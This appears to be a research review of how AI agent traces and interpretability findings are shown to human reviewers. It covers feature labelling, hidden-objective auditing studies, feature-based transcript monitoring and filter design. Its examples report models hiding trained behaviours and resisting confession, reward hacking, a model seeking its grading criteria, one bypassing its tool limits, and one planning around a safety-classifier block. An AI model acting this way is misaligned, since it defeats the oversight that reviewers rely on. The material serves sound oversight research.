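Anik's web page about the project, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), is more favourable. It reports that in a further task, where people wrote a critique of the system, those who got the detailed account in stages wrote the best critiques, with a workload close to that of people who read only a summary. It also reports that people preferred the summaries. The workload and preference claims both conflict with the abstract, and the page gives no figures for any of these findings.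 The critiques are the most interesting part for reviewers, because people had to find the system's weaknesses without a list of questions.

Each person saw only one version, so each version had about eight people if the groups were equal. Even with the data pooled into two groups of 16, a study this small can reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, so it could easily have missed a smaller reduction in workload. Zhou and colleagues cite research on clinical diagnosis systems in which layered explanations did reduce overload, so the question is still open.

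### How often people open the lower layers

None of these papers reports how often people opened the section they needed, which is the figure that matters most. Zhou and colleagues recorded every click but published no counts. Yan and colleagues logged when people opened panels and used features, but published only the share of time each of the eight experts spent in each panel, judged by cursor position. Two experts spent more than half of their time in the ordinary conversation with the agent. The other six spent most of theirs in the panel with the diagram, but that does not show how many icons they opened.

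The remaining evidence suggests that people open few of the details. Yan and colleagues observed that the experts typically began with the conversation, used the overview to find a relevant stretch, and then looked at the details there, as though answering a particular question, rather than following the whole trace. All four experts in an early trial of ReTrace also started from the summaries, and one said, "I would just not click the other small boxes."

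In the earlier comparison of three summaries of a browsing agent's work, participants went back to the full trace only 14 times in about 105 judgements.

Showing the detail up front doesn't guarantee that people will read it either. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes an online experiment in which people made decisions with suggestions from an AI system, some with an explanation on the same screen. People often spent very little time on the explanations, and some clearly did not look at them closely. Reviewers may therefore leave a layer unopened partly because people often skip detail anyway, and partly because opening it takes an extra click.

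### Why the gains look larger than in open-ended checking

The closest comparison is the browsing-agent display, which was effectively a layered view because it linked requirements and assumptions to the full trace.

| Study | Material | What people had to work out | Baseline | Layered or interactive view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Arithmetic solutions, nine in ten wrong | Whether there was an error, and at which step | 66% of faulty steps identified | 79% to 85% |
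| Yan and colleagues | Excerpts from coding sessions | The answer to a multiple-choice question about the excerpt | 76% correct | 95% |
| Felder and colleagues | A model's reasoning on three short problems | Whether the model's answer was right | 94% correct | 89% and 94% |
| Browsing-agent study | Answers and full traces, half of them wrong | Whether the agent's answer was right | 73% correct | 77%, possibly due to chance |

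People improved most when they had to find something in the record, but little or not at all when they had to decide whether the outcome was right. Outlines work well for looking things up, and a question gives people a reason to open a section, which an overview that looks sound does not. This probably explains much of the gain with VibeTrace.

This explains less of the result from Zhou and colleagues, whose students did not know what kind of error to expect. But each solution was short enough to read in full, so an unopened section could hide hardly anything. The screen also showed everything students needed to find the error, because they could check the arithmetic from the numbers in the problem. By contrast, the browsing agent's wrong ticket price looked as plausible as the right one, and reviewers could only check it on the aquarium's website.

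The comparison cannot prove this explanation, because the studies also differ in their participants, baselines and number of planted faults. The browsing study was also too small, and the problems in ReTrace too easy, to reliably reveal a gain in accuracy.

A fair test would give both groups the same traces, the same time and the same open question, such as whether the agent did anything it should not have done. The plain and layered versions would have the same headings, search function and red marks, and would differ only in whether the detail started open or closed. Most of the traces would have no faults. Whoever wrote the headings would not know where the faults were, and some would be under headings that look routine.

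Such a test would have to be much larger than the browsing study, which had 24 wrong answers per display. To reliably detect a rise in the hit rate from that study's 54% to 70%, researchers would need roughly 140 judgements of faulty traces per display, and more if each person made several.

The software should also record which sections each reviewer opened. Reviewers who missed a fault because they never opened the section containing it need a better overview, or a rule that makes them open some sections at random. Reviewers who opened that section and saw nothing wrong may need to be told what the agent was allowed to do.

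## Presenting what interpretability tools find inside a model

A reviewer can expand an agent's trace until they reach the words the agent wrote or received, but the data underlying an interpretability finding is only long lists of numbers. Somebody has to turn those numbers into labels, diagrams and sentences before a reviewer can use them, and each conversion loses information that the reviewer cannot recover by clicking through to more detail.

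### From numbers to labelled features

When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) present SAEfarer, a tool for examining a model that sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology. At the layer they study, the model produces 768 numbers for every token. Each number is hard to interpret on its own because it tends to respond to several unrelated things.

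A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, rewrites the list in terms of 6,144 features, of which at most eight can be active for any one token:

z = f(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Here x is the list of 768 activations, and z is the list of 6,144 feature values. The function f keeps the eight largest values and sets the rest to zero, and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of x from those eight. Training adjusts the W's and b's to bring x̂ as close to x as possible.

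The match is never perfect. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field, measure the shortfall as unexplained variance:

Unexplained variance = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²

The bars stand for the sum of the squared differences between two lists, and x̄ is the average list. If the result is 0.1, the features leave out a tenth of the variation in the model's activity, so labels and graphs built from them can't show that tenth.

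The autoencoder doesn't name its features. To label one, a person or another model has to read passages where the feature is active and decide what they have in common. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) used a small Google model with 16,384 features in each of 26 layers, or about 426,000 in total. At a minute each, one person would need more than three working years to label them. The paper used labels that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had written from the passages where each feature was most active, all drawn from a fixed collection of 36,864 short texts. If a feature also responds to something that never occurs in the collection, such as an agent hiding what it has done, the label won't include it.

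### A feature that looked like nuclear weapons

Kerrigan and colleagues show two sets of examples for one feature of the news model. The first comes from the passages where the feature was most active, and the second from passages where it was less active.

| Most active | Less active |
|---|---|
| Building atomic bombs | Sending troops to Afghanistan and Iraq |
| Using something as weapons (from a business article) | An attack, according to Israeli media |
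| Triggering nuclear weapons | A threat from Pakistan |
| Fears that someone could produce nuclear weapons | The authority to create autonomous states |
| Making nuclear weapons in defiance of someone | A prime minister's return to politics |
| The time needed to produce a nuclear weapon | An operation if negotiations break down |

Anyone who saw only the first column would probably label this feature "nuclear weapons", which fits five of the six examples. Judging by the snippets, that label fits none of the examples in the second column. Kerrigan and colleagues describe the weaker examples as being about international conflict more broadly, but even that description fits the prime minister example only loosely.

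A reviewer who sees the label "nuclear weapons" beside an article about troops may conclude that the model associates those troops with nuclear weapons, when the feature may only reflect that the article is about a conflict. The same misreading could happen in an audit. Suppose the strongest examples of a feature labelled "transgressive action" all showed sabotage, while the weaker ones only mentioned file permissions. The feature would be active when the invoice agent changed its permission setting, but also during every authorised permission change.

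Kerrigan and colleagues point out that weak activity tends to be noisier and less important than strong activity, which is a fair reason to label a feature from its strongest examples. But a reviewer reading that label also needs to know how active the feature was at the step in question, and ideally to see other passages where it was about equally active. SAEfarer shows the strongest examples by default and lets users choose a weaker range.

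SAEfarer's error statistics are less carefully designed. An article counts towards a feature's error rate if the feature is active on even one token, however weakly. The error rate shown beside the nuclear examples could therefore come mostly from articles about other subjects. Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest giving strong activity more weight.

Labels can also fail to describe passages where a feature is strongly active. One feature in ConceptViz had the label "references to plants and plant-related topics", but it was also highly active on the word "plant" in a passage about a factory. ConceptViz plots how active a feature is in each passage against how well the passage matches the label. Passages with high activity and a poor match stand out, which is how an expert found this one.

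### From a graph to a written account

The next step is to link the features into an attribution graph. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes a tool that draws such graphs for OLMo-2, an openly available language model. ELIA works from a simplified stand-in for the model's computation, with 512 features per layer, so the arrows in its graphs are accurate only to the extent that the stand-in behaves like the model.

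To make a graph readable, tools usually drop the nodes and arrows with the least estimated influence on the output. Suppose a graph has 410 nodes, and ten of them account for 80% of the influence on the answer while the other 400 account for 0.05% each. Keeping only those ten leaves a diagram that fits on a page. But if 100 of the dropped nodes all responded to signs that the model was being tested, the diagram would leave out their combined influence of 5%, which might matter a great deal to an auditor.

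Researchers can check a pruned graph by switching off everything outside it and measuring how much of the model's performance remains. Barez and colleagues call this sufficiency:

Sufficiency = performance with only the kept parts ÷ performance of the whole model

Such a check can produce an awkward result, as it did for one project in *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), a study of the code behind interpretability research. The project examined a circuit, a set of model parts that supposedly carries out a task. The project's own code calculated that the circuit kept −4.2% of the original performance. A negative figure would mean that the circuit alone slightly favoured the wrong answer, which a diagram of the circuit could not have shown.

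Eidt and Feldhus ran the opposite check on ELIA by switching off the features and paths it had selected. This changed the model's output much more than switching off random ones, which is good evidence that the selected parts matter. The check doesn't show how much the parts ELIA left out matter.

ELIA then passes a picture of the graph and a summary of its most active features to Qwen2.5-VL, an Alibaba model that can read images, and Qwen writes an explanation in ordinary language. To check the explanation, Qwen splits it into separate claims. ELIA compares some of these with the data using fixed rules, and Qwen judges the rest. Between 96% and 98% of the claims about graphs passed. Eidt and Feldhus call these scores "uniformly perfect", although their table shows that a few claims failed.

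The check is weaker than those percentages suggest. In one published example, the explanation describes the model moving from basic syntax and key terms to a more nuanced understanding, but the features it cites do not follow that order. A feature labelled "country capitals" appears in layer 4, before "article usage" in layer 7, and several "article structures" features appear as late as layer 21. Qwen still accepted the claim about growing understanding, partly because it fitted a general principle about what middle layers do. ELIA also checks references to features by comparing the explanation's labels with those on the graph, so a wrong label on the graph passes if Qwen copies it correctly.

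Even an accurate account can use words too strong for the method behind it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) has a checklist that matches wording to evidence. If researchers have only observed that a feature is active in articles about weapons, they can say that it "encodes" weapons. To say that it "causes" an output, they have to change the feature's activity and see whether the output changes. To say what the model would have done if the feature had been different, they also have to swap activity between two inputs. Reviewers don't have to read the graph themselves to ask which of these tests the researchers ran.

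### What three user studies measured

People can like and understand an explanation and still draw the wrong conclusion about the model. Sun (2026) distinguishes three qualities of an explanation in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*: plausibility (whether it seems coherent and understandable), utility (whether it helps people achieve their goals) and faithfulness (whether it reflects how the model reached its output). The user studies of ELIA, SAEfarer and ConceptViz mainly measured plausibility and ease of use.

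| Tool | Participants | Task | Measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELIA | 18 computer science undergraduates, mostly with little or moderate experience of language models | Use three pages of analyses, in about an hour | Ratings, interviews and three multiple-choice questions per page | 95% to 100% of answers correct, depending on experience |
| SAEfarer | 5 PhD students in interpretability or explainability | Explore the news model freely for 30 minutes of a two-hour call | Usability questionnaire and interviews | Average usability score of 79 out of 100 |
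| ConceptViz | 12 computer science students who had taken part in language model research | Find the feature closest to "negative emotions", then explore a topic of their choice, for 20 minutes each | Ten ratings and interviews | Average ratings of 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5 |

Only the ELIA study tested comprehension. Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the AI-written explanations helped close the gap between novices and experts, because students' scores did not correlate significantly with their experience (0.30, p = 0.23). This is weak evidence, since a study needs about 85 people to detect a correlation of that size reliably. Nearly everyone also answered nearly everything correctly, so the questions were probably too easy to separate the groups. No students used ELIA without the written explanations, so the explanations may have made no difference. Students also often relied on the person running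 the session for context.

The interviews are more useful here. Students were often overwhelmed when a display showed too much at once, and Eidt and Feldhus name the main circuit graph as an example. But students rated the page with that graph significantly higher than the page with heatmaps, and almost all of their answers overall were correct. The study didn't include a simpler version of the graph, so it can't show whether being overwhelmed made their judgements worse.

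Kerrigan and colleagues asked their five participants which features were associated with the news model's mistakes, a task close to looking for faults. Some participants found features with high error rates but could not tell whether the model was wrong or the article was mislabeled in the dataset. They wanted to read the whole article, but SAEfarer showed only a few words around each active token. The short snippets also made it hard to test a guess about a feature, because copying a snippet into the tool did not always reproduce the feature's activity. Kerrigan and colleagues did not score how many faults the participants found.

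Li and colleagues could have used the search for a "negative emotions" feature to measure ConceptViz's success objectively, but they report only ratings and comments. Their best example of finding a fault is the expert who noticed the factory, which shows that people can find faults with the tool but not how often they would.

None of the three studies measured whether people can detect a fault in a model. *The Story is Not the Science* counts faults that people found in research projects, not in models. Human experts and an AI evaluator used the same checklists to review interpretability studies, reran the code and tested whether the findings held more generally. The experts identified 20 issues that the AI evaluator missed, and the evaluator found issues that people may overlook. They sometimes disagreed about how much evidence was enough. For example, the evaluator might accept that a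 finding carried over to another model after checking only the early layers, which the experts considered insufficient.

### Audits with a known answer

Researchers can measure detection by hiding something in a model and seeing whether auditors find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scores that guide training) and to conceal this objective. Four teams of people who had not been told the objective searched for it with auditing tools. Three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*.

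The teams' results are better evidence than any satisfaction rating, because each team either found the objective or did not. But three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The game also used a single, faulty model, so it can't measure how often teams raise false alarms, and four teams are too few to compare ways of presenting findings.

Games like this are hard to repeat because auditors who have learned the answer cannot search for it again. Sheshadri and colleagues instead used an AI investigator built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or inventing citations. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it, and used two methods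 to train the models not to confess, which gave them 56 models in total.

The investigator could write up to 25,000 tokens while questioning a model. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

| What the investigator had | Successful runs |
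|---|---|
| Ordinary chat with the model | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a tool that has the model continue raw text, answer from a given opening or write the user's next message | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| The same three tools, with another AI model writing many varied prompts at once | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Chat, plus 50 summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat with a second reply from a version of the model altered to be more honest | 22.3% |

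Allowing ten guesses makes success easier than it would be in a real review, where someone would have to follow up the nine wrong ones.

Tools that use the model's internal activity gave mixed results. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points. Feature labels helped in some cases. With chat alone, the investigator recognised one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. When it also had labels, some of which concerned AI governance and regulation, it succeeded in 8.

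### Whether overload explains the gap

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence when tested separately but did not make the investigator more successful. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and offer three explanations for it.

The simplest explanation is that the investigator didn't use its tools well. In two-thirds of the runs where it had the basic tool for continuing raw text, it never called the tool. Overload cannot explain that, because the investigator had not seen any of the tool's output.

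The investigator also had trouble turning evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results directly into its code. The feature labels pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Another model became much peppier as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy. Both errors seem to come from the difficulty of the judgement rather than from too much information.

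The explanation closest to overload is that noisy tools distracted the investigator. With the Petri summaries, it succeeded about 41 fewer times in 896 runs than with chat alone. When the investigator read the summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. The summaries helped it find models that deferred to users who were wrong (41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but it got worse at finding models that withheld information to protect animals (37 of 64, down from 60).

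On average, then, more information made the investigator's judgement slightly worse, which counts as overload in the sense used here. This is probably because it relied too much on the summaries, rather than because it had too much to read. Reading the summaries did not use up its 25,000-token allowance, which excluded tool output.

Length is also a poor explanation because the most successful tools could return 100 replies at once. The altered "honest" replies did the most damage. They were misleading rather than too long, because the altered models often admitted to faults they did not have.

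Sheshadri and colleagues say that raw output from the interpretability tools was too long and noisy for the investigator agent to use directly. They removed low-level features and then any token whose active features had no common theme. They tried eleven cut-offs for this second filter and found that low ones left too much noise and high ones removed too much material. They chose a cut-off by asking another AI model how much of the remaining output was strong evidence of the hidden behaviour. Running the investigator agent with each version of the filtered output would have been a much better test of overload.

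The separate tests of the tools cannot settle the question either. In one, the judging model already knew the hidden behaviour, so it could recognise relevant evidence much more easily than the investigator could. In the other, the judging model had to guess the behaviour, but its feature lists came from a single question, while the investigator's came from 50. The investigator may have done worse because it had more material, because the other questions were less revealing, or for some other reason.

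None of these results come from human reviewers. An experienced auditor might make connections that Claude Haiku 4.5 missed, but might also get tired or skip most of a long list. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as AI agents improve, but that would not show whether it narrows for people. The Petri result suggests that people given a ready-made summary may also do less checking of their own. A team could test this by counting the checks its reviewers make with and without the summary.

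The results apply more directly when an AI agent investigates a model first and people read its conclusions. Those people will probably never learn about anything the agent misses.

### Four tests with people

Barez and colleagues propose four tests of whether interpretability findings help people. In the prediction test, people see an explanation of part of a model and predict what the model will do with new inputs. Researchers compare them with people who have no explanation:

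Explanation utility = P(correct with the explanation) − P(correct without it)

The result depends heavily on which inputs are tested. People given only the label "nuclear weapons" would expect the news model's feature to be active in most of its strongest examples but in none of the six weaker ones, so a test that used only strong examples would make the label look excellent. Researchers should report hits and false alarms separately.

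In the identification test, people see outputs that contain errors and try to find the cause, with and without an explanation. Researchers measure their accuracy and time. The test measures diagnosis, since people already know something is wrong.

In the intervention test, people use an explanation to propose a fix, and researchers check whether the fix works. A persuasive but false explanation is less likely to do well because the model's behaviour has to improve. But the test starts from a known error, and someone who understands the error may not know how to fix it.

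In the agreement test, several people describe the same finding, for example by summarising the passages where a feature is most active. Researchers then measure how well the descriptions match one another and the machine-written label. Disagreement would be a useful warning, but agreement does not prove much, because the people and the machine might all label the news feature "nuclear weapons" if they saw only its strongest examples.

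Barez and colleagues warn that human studies are expensive and that expertise can distort the results. An explanation that makes sense to an interpretability researcher may mean little to a biosecurity specialist, and vice versa. Anyone running these studies for a review team should therefore recruit participants with the same background as the reviewers.

The four tests also leave out an auditor's usual first question, which is whether anything is wrong at all. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their 56 models, so researchers could mix some of them with models that have no implanted behaviour and ask human auditors to tell them apart. False alarms would need careful scoring, because ordinary models also have quirks that an auditor could reasonably report.

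## Hiding detail that is judged irrelevant

A sparse autoencoder can output activations for thousands of features at every token of a trace, so a reviewer sees only the few that somebody has chosen to show. The selection should direct the reviewer's time to the items most likely to contain a fault, because a bad selection hides the fault.

### Four strengths of suppression

Suppose a filter wrongly rates the permission change at step 212 of the invoice repair as routine. The designer of the display can treat routine steps in four ways, listed here from weakest to strongest:

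| Strength | What happens to step 212 | How the reviewer can still find it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking low | It moves to 280th place in a list ordered by relevance | By reading almost to the end of the list |
| Dimming | It stays in place, in pale grey type | By reading the grey text |
| Collapsing | It sits behind a line that says "41 routine steps" | By opening the line |
| Removing | It disappears from the display | By going back to the original record |

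Ranking leaves every word legible but breaks up the sequence. If the permission change is ranked 280th, it may be far from the edit it made possible, and a reviewer who gets that far may not see why it matters. Dimming keeps the sequence, but the trace is still 300 steps long. Collapsing keeps the order and shortens the trace, but people seem to open few collapsed sections. If steps are removed, the reviewer can't correct the filter's mistake from the display. With a line such as "41 steps removed", they would at least know to ask about the missing steps.

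### Choosing training transcripts by feature activity

During the training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used feature activity to decide which training transcripts people should read. The procedure had five steps:

1. An automated pipeline used pairs of contrasting examples to find features for a list of concepts chosen beforehand, including deception, unsafe behaviour, reward hacking, distress and awareness of being tested. The researchers added features they had noticed while studying individual transcripts.
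2. They periodically sampled transcripts from post-training, the later stage of training, and recorded the highest value that each feature reached anywhere in a transcript.
3. They flagged a transcript if that value fell in the 99th percentile relative to a reference collection, known as a calibration set.
4. A pipeline built on Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. The researchers removed clusters in which the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story with a deceitful character.
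5. They filtered the remaining clusters for notable or concerning behaviour, and people read the most concerning ones.

In one transcript found this way, a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the file system for information about how its work would be scored, and it eventually found the grading criteria. In another, the model was working in a web browser, concluded that its tools could not do the task, and used the application finder to run commands directly. In a third, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. This was a valid solution, but a feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing was active as the model considered it. Anthropic was concerned that training on such episodes might teach the model to ignore implied restrictions.

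Feature activity can point to things that a word search would miss. In a separate case, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions flag into a script, and the model planned a way around the block. Features related to secrecy and evasion were active as it wrote the plan, although the text mentioned neither. This activity did not establish bad intent. Descriptions from another Anthropic tool, which puts activations into words, suggested that the model saw the workaround as legitimate.

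The 99th percentile cutoff controls how much material gets through, regardless of how serious it is. Among transcripts that resemble the calibration set, each feature flags about one in a hundred, whether the behaviour is rare or common. If 5% of those transcripts involved deception, a single deception feature could flag at most a fifth of the deceptive ones. Using many features catches more but also lets more material through. Fifty features that varied independently would flag about 40% of all transcripts at least once, which is one reason for the clustering step. Long transcripts are also more likely to be flagged than short ones, because they contain more tokens at which a feature might reach a high value.

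Anthropic presents the three transcripts as a few examples out of many more and as evidence that this kind of monitoring can be useful. The transcripts show that the procedure finds behaviour worth reading about. But the description of the procedure includes no estimate of how many concerning transcripts fell below the threshold or were missed because the pipeline had put them in a harmless-looking cluster.

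### Scanners for transcripts

Inspect Scout, a free tool that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built with Meridian Labs, can make a similar selection from transcript text. It runs scanners, functions that take a chosen part of a transcript and return a short, readable result. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists ready-made scanners for refusals, signs that a model has detected it is being tested, and attempts to use unavailable tools. Users can also write their own scanners and run them on thousands of transcripts in parallel.

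A scanner by itself hides nothing. It becomes a filter when people read only the transcripts it flags.

UK AISI recommends settling the purpose of the analysis first, then organising the transcripts and reading at least a few by hand. The team next turns its broad question into concrete signals that a scanner could find. It also has to choose which content to scan, such as user messages, the model's reasoning or its tool calls. That choice can exclude a fault before the scanner runs. In the invoice repair, a scanner that read only the agent's messages to the user would miss the permission change, which happened in a tool call.

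After the first run, the team compares a subset of the results with a ground truth, the answers it accepts as correct. UK AISI says one person can do this when the question is objective, such as whether the agent produced valid code. A subjective question, such as whether an output was harmful, may need several people, because they may disagree or be biased. For the invoice repair, one person could check whether the agent changed a permission, but several should judge whether it exceeded its authority.

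The subset should include transcripts that the scanner did not flag. Suppose a scanner flags 300 of 10,000 transcripts, and the team reads 100 of the flagged ones and finds a real fault in 80. The team can then estimate that about 240 of the 300 contain real faults, but it can't estimate how many of the other 9,700 do. If it reads 100 of those at random and finds no faults, the fault rate across all 9,700 could still be almost 3%, at the 95% confidence level. The scanner would then have missed about 290 faults and caught only 45% of the total.

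### When a filter pays

A filter that misses half of the faults can still be worth using, because a reviewer with too much to read misses faults as well. A simple model makes the comparison:

Chance that a fault is caught = r × q(m)

Here r is the chance that the filter keeps the fault, and q(m) is the chance that a reviewer who is shown m items notices it. Without a filter, r is 1 and the reviewer faces all M items, so the chance is q(M). The filter therefore pays when:

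r > q(M) ÷ q(m)

In a hypothetical audit, a reviewer notices a given fault 20% of the time among 1,000 items and 80% of the time among 50. A filter that cuts the 1,000 items to 50 and keeps 90% of the faults would raise the catch rate from 20% to 72% (0.9 × 0.8). The filter would help as long as it kept more than a quarter of the faults (0.2 ÷ 0.8).

The threshold is that low only because the reviewer finds so few faults without help. If a patient reviewer would have found 60% of the faults among the 1,000 items, the filter would have to keep more than 75% of those faults.

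Most real procedures also have several filters in a row. After sampling, Anthropic's procedure makes four selections, through the threshold, the two cluster filters and the choice of what people read. If each kept 90% of the faulty transcripts that reached it, only about 66% would be left at the end. The 90% is invented too, but the losses compound whatever the figures are.

The model makes several assumptions:

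- **Only the number of items affects q.** In practice, the surrounding steps may be what makes a fault recognisable. A permission change shown by itself looks less odd than one that comes straight after the agent has been refused access.
- **The filter's misses have nothing to do with how noticeable a fault is.** If the filter mostly keeps glaring faults, the true catch rate will be higher than r × q(m), but the subtle faults will be almost entirely absent from it.
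- **One value of r fits every fault.** It will be much lower for faults the filter was not built to find.
- **All misses are equally harmful, and false alarms cost nothing.**
- **Reviewers never look at what the filter suppresses.** This is only true of removal.

To drop the last assumption, let s be the chance that a reviewer notices a fault in the suppressed material:

Chance that a fault is caught = r × q(m) + (1 − r) × s

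With removal, s is zero. With dimming, s might be 0.1, but the grey items still take up room, so q might fall from 0.8 to 0.7. For a filter that keeps 90% of faults, removal then gives a catch rate of 72% and dimming 64%. For one that keeps only 30%, removal gives 24% and dimming 28%. The two methods are equal when the filter keeps 50%. These numbers are also invented, but a useful general rule is that a team should use weaker suppression when it trusts its filter less.

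A team can estimate r by reading a sample of what the filter left out. Estimating q is harder because it takes human reviewers, planted faults and lists of several lengths. Some evidence from industrial alarms suggests that q does not fall steadily as the list grows. Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* says that students performed almost equally well with anywhere from one to ten alarms in ten minutes, but significantly worse with twenty. Where q is flat, q(m) equals q(M) and the break-even value of r is 1, so a filter that ever drops a fault does more harm than good. Grouping the alarms by priority, a mild form of ranking, improved the students' performance by about 40%.

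### Highlights in document matching

In the model, people do worse with a filter than without one if r is low enough. *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found a similar effect with highlighted text. The 271 participants read a short summary and had up to three minutes to decide which of three news articles it came from. They also saw a language model's score for how similar each article was to the summary.

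Each person answered four easy questions and twelve hard ones. In the hard questions, all three articles covered the same topic and differed only in small details. The article with the highest score was the right one only a third of the time, so following the scores was no better than guessing.

The researchers randomly assigned people to see the scores alone or the scores with one of four kinds of highlighting.

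| Highlighting | What it marked | Hard questions answered correctly | Average time per hard question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 46.6% | 41.7 seconds |
| SHAP, a general method for explaining models | Words that raised or lowered the similarity score | 35.2% | Shorter than with none |
| BERTSum, a general summariser | Three key sentences in the article | 36.7% | 48.9 seconds |
| Co-occurrence, made for this task | Sentences that shared the most wording with each sentence of the summary | Higher than with none | Shorter than with none |
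| Semantic, made for this task | Sentences closest in meaning to each sentence of the summary | 58.6% | 32.9 seconds |

All four differences in accuracy from the group without highlights were statistically significant, and the researchers had preregistered the comparisons. On easy questions, the highlights made no significant difference to accuracy.

Highlighting part of a text has much the same effect as dimming the rest. In Kim and colleagues' study, people had every article in full, but those shown highlights from the two general-purpose methods, SHAP and BERTSum, did little better than chance, probably because those methods often failed to highlight the detail that mattered. The summaries had been edited where necessary so that only one article matched every point. In one case, the deciding point was that river levels were rising. Both task-specific methods marked it clearly in the right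 article, while SHAP and BERTSum did not.

There may have been other causes. SHAP coloured many words, and its users were the most likely to say there were too many highlights. But BERTSum marked only three sentences per article and did about as badly, so clutter can't be the whole explanation. SHAP also explains why an article got its score, which is not much use when the score is usually wrong.

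The task-specific methods worked because Kim and colleagues knew that people needed to check each detail of a summary against an article. A reviewer checking an agent's report against its trace has a similar job, so highlighting the steps closest to each claim seems worth trying. This might well expose a false claim about the tests in the invoice repair, but it would not reveal the permission change, which the report never mentions.

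Most people in all four highlighting groups said the highlights were helpful, even in the two groups that did worse than people without highlights.

### Dimmed aircraft

Naval officers and power-plant operators have long had to pick out a few important signals on crowded displays. Research on these displays compares some of the same levels of suppression with experienced people, though whether its results carry over to reviewing AI systems is untested.

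In *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays*, St John, Smallman and colleagues (2005) had 27 experienced US Navy users monitor a crowded airspace in a realistic simulation and take defensive action against serious threats. An algorithm continuously assessed how threatening each aircraft was and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones. The baseline was the same task without dimming.

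With dimming, responses to threatening aircraft were 25% more timely. The benefit was greatest for threats towards the edges of the display, and 25 of the 27 users preferred the dimmed version. Dimming had very little effect on which aircraft users judged to be serious threats, so the gain was in time rather than in the hit rate.

The users didn't fully trust the algorithm and spot-checked its assessments, which St John and colleagues considered appropriate. Dimming makes these checks easy because the aircraft stay on the screen. The checks may explain why people's judgements changed so little, though the experiment did not compare dimming with removal.

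A reviewer could spot-check dimmed steps in a trace the same way, but each check would probably take longer. The Navy users also knew what they were looking for, and the algorithm rated aircraft for exactly that.

### Control-room alarms

During the first few minutes of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, more than 100 alarms went off, and the operators had trouble telling which were important. Engineers have since developed many ways to reduce the number of alarms. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000) reports an experiment on two of these methods and reviews earlier experiments.

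The report's terms differ from those used here. "Filtering" means removing alarms altogether, "suppression" means hiding them until an operator asks for them (collapsing), and "prioritization" means ranking them.

Six two-person crews from a Finnish nuclear plant took part, using a full simulator in Norway. The operators had an average of about ten years' experience. Each crew handled 16 simulated disturbances, for a total of 96 trials. The alarm system used one of three levels of processing:

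- The baseline showed every alarm.
- Moderate processing picked out nuisance alarms, such as status messages, alarms that did not apply to the plant's current state and alarms set off by momentary fluctuations. This cut the number by about half.
- Maximum processing also picked out redundant alarms, such as those for the consequences of a problem that already had an alarm of its own. This cut the number by about three-quarters.

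In some trials, the display collapsed the alarms the system had picked out, so operators saw them only on request. In others, those alarms appeared on separate low-priority lists and made no sound. The researchers measured how the plant and the crew performed, how demanding the operators found the work, and how well they understood the situation. To test understanding, they paused the simulation, blanked the screens and asked the operators questions.

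Every crew detected and handled every disturbance, and the processing made little difference to any of these measures. The few effects that appeared mostly depended on how complex the disturbance was. The researchers ran so many statistical tests that they expected some results to be due to chance.

With only six crews, the experiment could have missed a useful improvement. But the researchers think the effects really were small. The operators had plenty of other information, and they changed their approach when the alarms became too numerous. One said that once he knew what the disturbance was, he ignored the alarms and watched the plant displays.

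The operators had much clearer preferences. All 12 ranked the unprocessed alarms last, and ten ranked maximum processing first. Ten also preferred collapsing alarms over putting them in separate low-priority lists, which they said contained little of use and might distract someone or be mistaken for the main list. Since people in the document-matching study liked highlights that made them less accurate, these preferences don't show that collapsing is safer.

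The earlier experiments in the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review had mixed results. Baker and colleagues removed about half of the alarms, which had little effect on performance. Crews detected 81% of events that came early in a scenario but only 51% of those that came late, and removing alarms did not help with the late ones. The comparison also changed the display, so it cannot show the effect of the filter alone. Fujita used colour to show the priority of alarms and tested nine crews of three. The crews identified the first fault no faster than with an ordinary system, but noticed a second fault sooner in three of four scenarios.

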